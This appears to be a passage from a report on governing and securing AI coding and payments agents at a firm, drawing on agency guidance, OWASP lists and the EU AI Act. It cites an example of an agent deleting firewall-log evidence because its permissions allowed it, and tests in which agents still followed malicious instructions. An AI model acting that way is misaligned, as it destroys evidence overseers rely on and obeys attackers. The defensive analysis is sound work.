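The firm can require human approval for irreversible actions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. They also recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person approve any request to delete logs. In their example, an employee asks an agent that installs security patches to install one and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the evidence in them because its permissions allow it.

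Approval works only if the person reads the request. Suppose the firm has 50 developers, each with an agent that asks for approval 30 times a day. At one minute each, those 1,500 decisions would take 25 hours a day. Most developers would soon approve requests without reading them. Bengio and colleagues similarly warn about cognitive overload and people's tendency to trust automated suggestions. The firm could require approval only for refunds, installations, deletions, publishing and anything that reaches the main branch, and rely on the sandbox to contain the rest.

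### How much do these measures help?

Researchers have tested some of these safeguards, but rarely in working companies. In tests by Schmotz and colleagues, agents given a written prohibition were less likely to follow ambiguous malicious instructions, but sometimes still followed them. Corelight's test showed that pinning keeps a server's libraries unchanged, but did not show that it prevented an attack. The case for separate credentials and sandboxes rests mostly on how they work. For example, if a key is correctly configured to have no access to the live ledger, a thief cannot use it to open the ledger.

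The evidence is weakest on organisational measures. The review by Chen and colleagues found that research on agent security is weak on deployment controls, governance and withdrawing permissions, and 37 of the 50 papers it covered were preprints that had not been peer reviewed. The joint guidance from the six agencies does not estimate how much each recommendation reduces harm. None of the studies of neglected instruction files tested whether naming an owner improves maintenance, although it seems likely to.

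### Official and professional guidance

The joint guidance from the six agencies is the most detailed official advice. CISA, one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May 2026. It is not binding, but it is stricter than many companies' current practice because it advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A coding agent that works on test data and cannot push to the main branch might qualify, but an agent that issues refunds would not. The agencies also want companies to manage these risks within their existing security programmes, so a firm does not need a separate department for agents.

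OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025 (OWASP, 2025). The Singapore companion report uses that list as one of its starting points. On 1 September 2026, OWASP announced a new Top 10 for LLM applications and an Agent Control Standard (OWASP, 2026).

OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026) addresses the payments firm's problem more directly but is less mature. In March 2026 it was still an incubator project preparing for launch. It rates malicious skills and supply-chain attacks as critical risks, and changes after installation, poor scanning and a lack of governance as medium risks. To improve governance, it recommends an inventory of skills and an audit log. The list is useful for finding gaps, but companies should check its technical details. For instance, it gives `skill.json`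 as Claude Code's skill format, while Anthropic's documentation describes SKILL.md.

European agencies have also begun to address the software around the model. CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions, has published "Beyond the model: backdoors in AI agent harnesses", a notice that lists plugins and skills among the components running alongside a coding agent. In Finland, Traficom's *Cybersecurity of AI agents* (2026) gives advice on designing and building agents securely.

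Governments elsewhere mostly agree on least privilege. Bengio and colleagues cite guidance from Singapore, the United States and China, including advice from China's industry ministry that agents should never run with administrator privileges. They note that least privilege is not yet an enforceable regulation.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its duties on logging and human oversight apply only to high-risk systems. These include systems for recruiting staff or assessing whether a person is creditworthy. The Act exempts fraud detection from the credit category. An agent that only helps to write code is therefore unlikely to count as high-risk, even at a payments firm. The Act can also apply to a firm outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output.

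Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. This duty falls on the provider, usually the company that developed the system. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also keep any automatic logs under their control for at least six months.

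Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

A company can take on heavier legal duties by changing what an agent is used for. If the payments firm adapted a general-purpose agent to decide which customers get credit, Article 25 could make the firm the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to meet the design and documentation requirements itself. A quickly written skill might be enough to change the agent's purpose, so whoever approves skills should know which uses the Act lists as high-risk.

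A firm could comply with these articles and still not know why an agent acted. The Act requires a record of events relevant to risk and monitoring, not a copy of every instruction the model received, so a compliant log could omit the skill that caused a wrong decision.

### Do companies know what their agents read?

It is unclear how many organisations keep an inventory of their agents' skills and instruction files. Arbel, in *AI agent skills are becoming the next enterprise supply chain risk*, writes that many do not yet have the tools to tell who wrote a skill, who approved it and where teams use it. He gives no figures, and he works for JFrog, which sells software for managing such components.

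OWASP supports its entry on missing governance with "53K exposed instances with no SOC visibility", meaning copies of OpenClaw that companies' security teams could not see. OWASP seems to have merged two findings here. According to the project's timeline, SecurityScorecard counted more than 135,000 copies of OpenClaw exposed to the internet and linked over 53,000 of them to earlier breaches. Bitdefender separately found employees running OpenClaw on company devices without the security team's knowledge. Both companies sell security products, and neither finding shows what share of organisations lacks an inventory.

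The payments firm can answer the question by counting how many items in a week of captured sessions are missing from its inventory. That number would be more useful to the firm than an industry average.

### Central approval or local freedom?

Security teams and developers often disagree about who should decide what an agent may load. Arbel argues for central control through a single company-wide registry, in which every skill has an owner, a version and an approval record. He prefers a registry that works with several vendors' agents, so that the company can switch between them. He says the registry is not meant to slow teams down, but he offers no evidence that it won't.

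The opposing worry is that developers who have to wait for approval will use their own tools without telling anyone. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an association of leading AI developers, acknowledges that security measures can make agents harder to use. Bitdefender's *Technical Advisory* describes personal OpenClaw agents appearing on company networks. This shows that unofficial use happens, but it doesn't show that slow approval causes it, since some employees may have installed OpenClaw simply because it was popular.

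The alternative is to let developers install what they like but strictly limit what their agents can access. A malicious skill does little damage on an isolated machine that holds no valuable credentials. But isolation does not protect the quality of the work. An agent can follow a stale refund limit or the wrong one of two skills without leaving its sandbox, and the mistake reaches customers when a developer approves the code. The limits must also be loose enough for the agent to do its job, and a payments agent will sometimes need real data.

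A company can combine the two by matching the review to the agent's access. Suppose 60 developers at the payments firm each want two new skills a month. At half an hour per review, central approval would take 60 hours a month, more than a third of one person's time. If only a quarter of the skills are for agents with access to customer data, live systems or outside publishing, the firm could review those centrally in 15 hours a month. Developers could try the others in a sandbox without approval, as long as a colleague reviews any skill before it enters a shared repository.

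This depends on the sandbox staying isolated. A text-only skill that was harmless there can cause harm through whatever access the agent gains later, so the firm should review everything an agent has already installed when it moves that agent to live data. The firm could also track how long developers wait for approval and how many unapproved skills turn up in captured sessions. If both rise, the security team should speed up its reviews before adding more rules.
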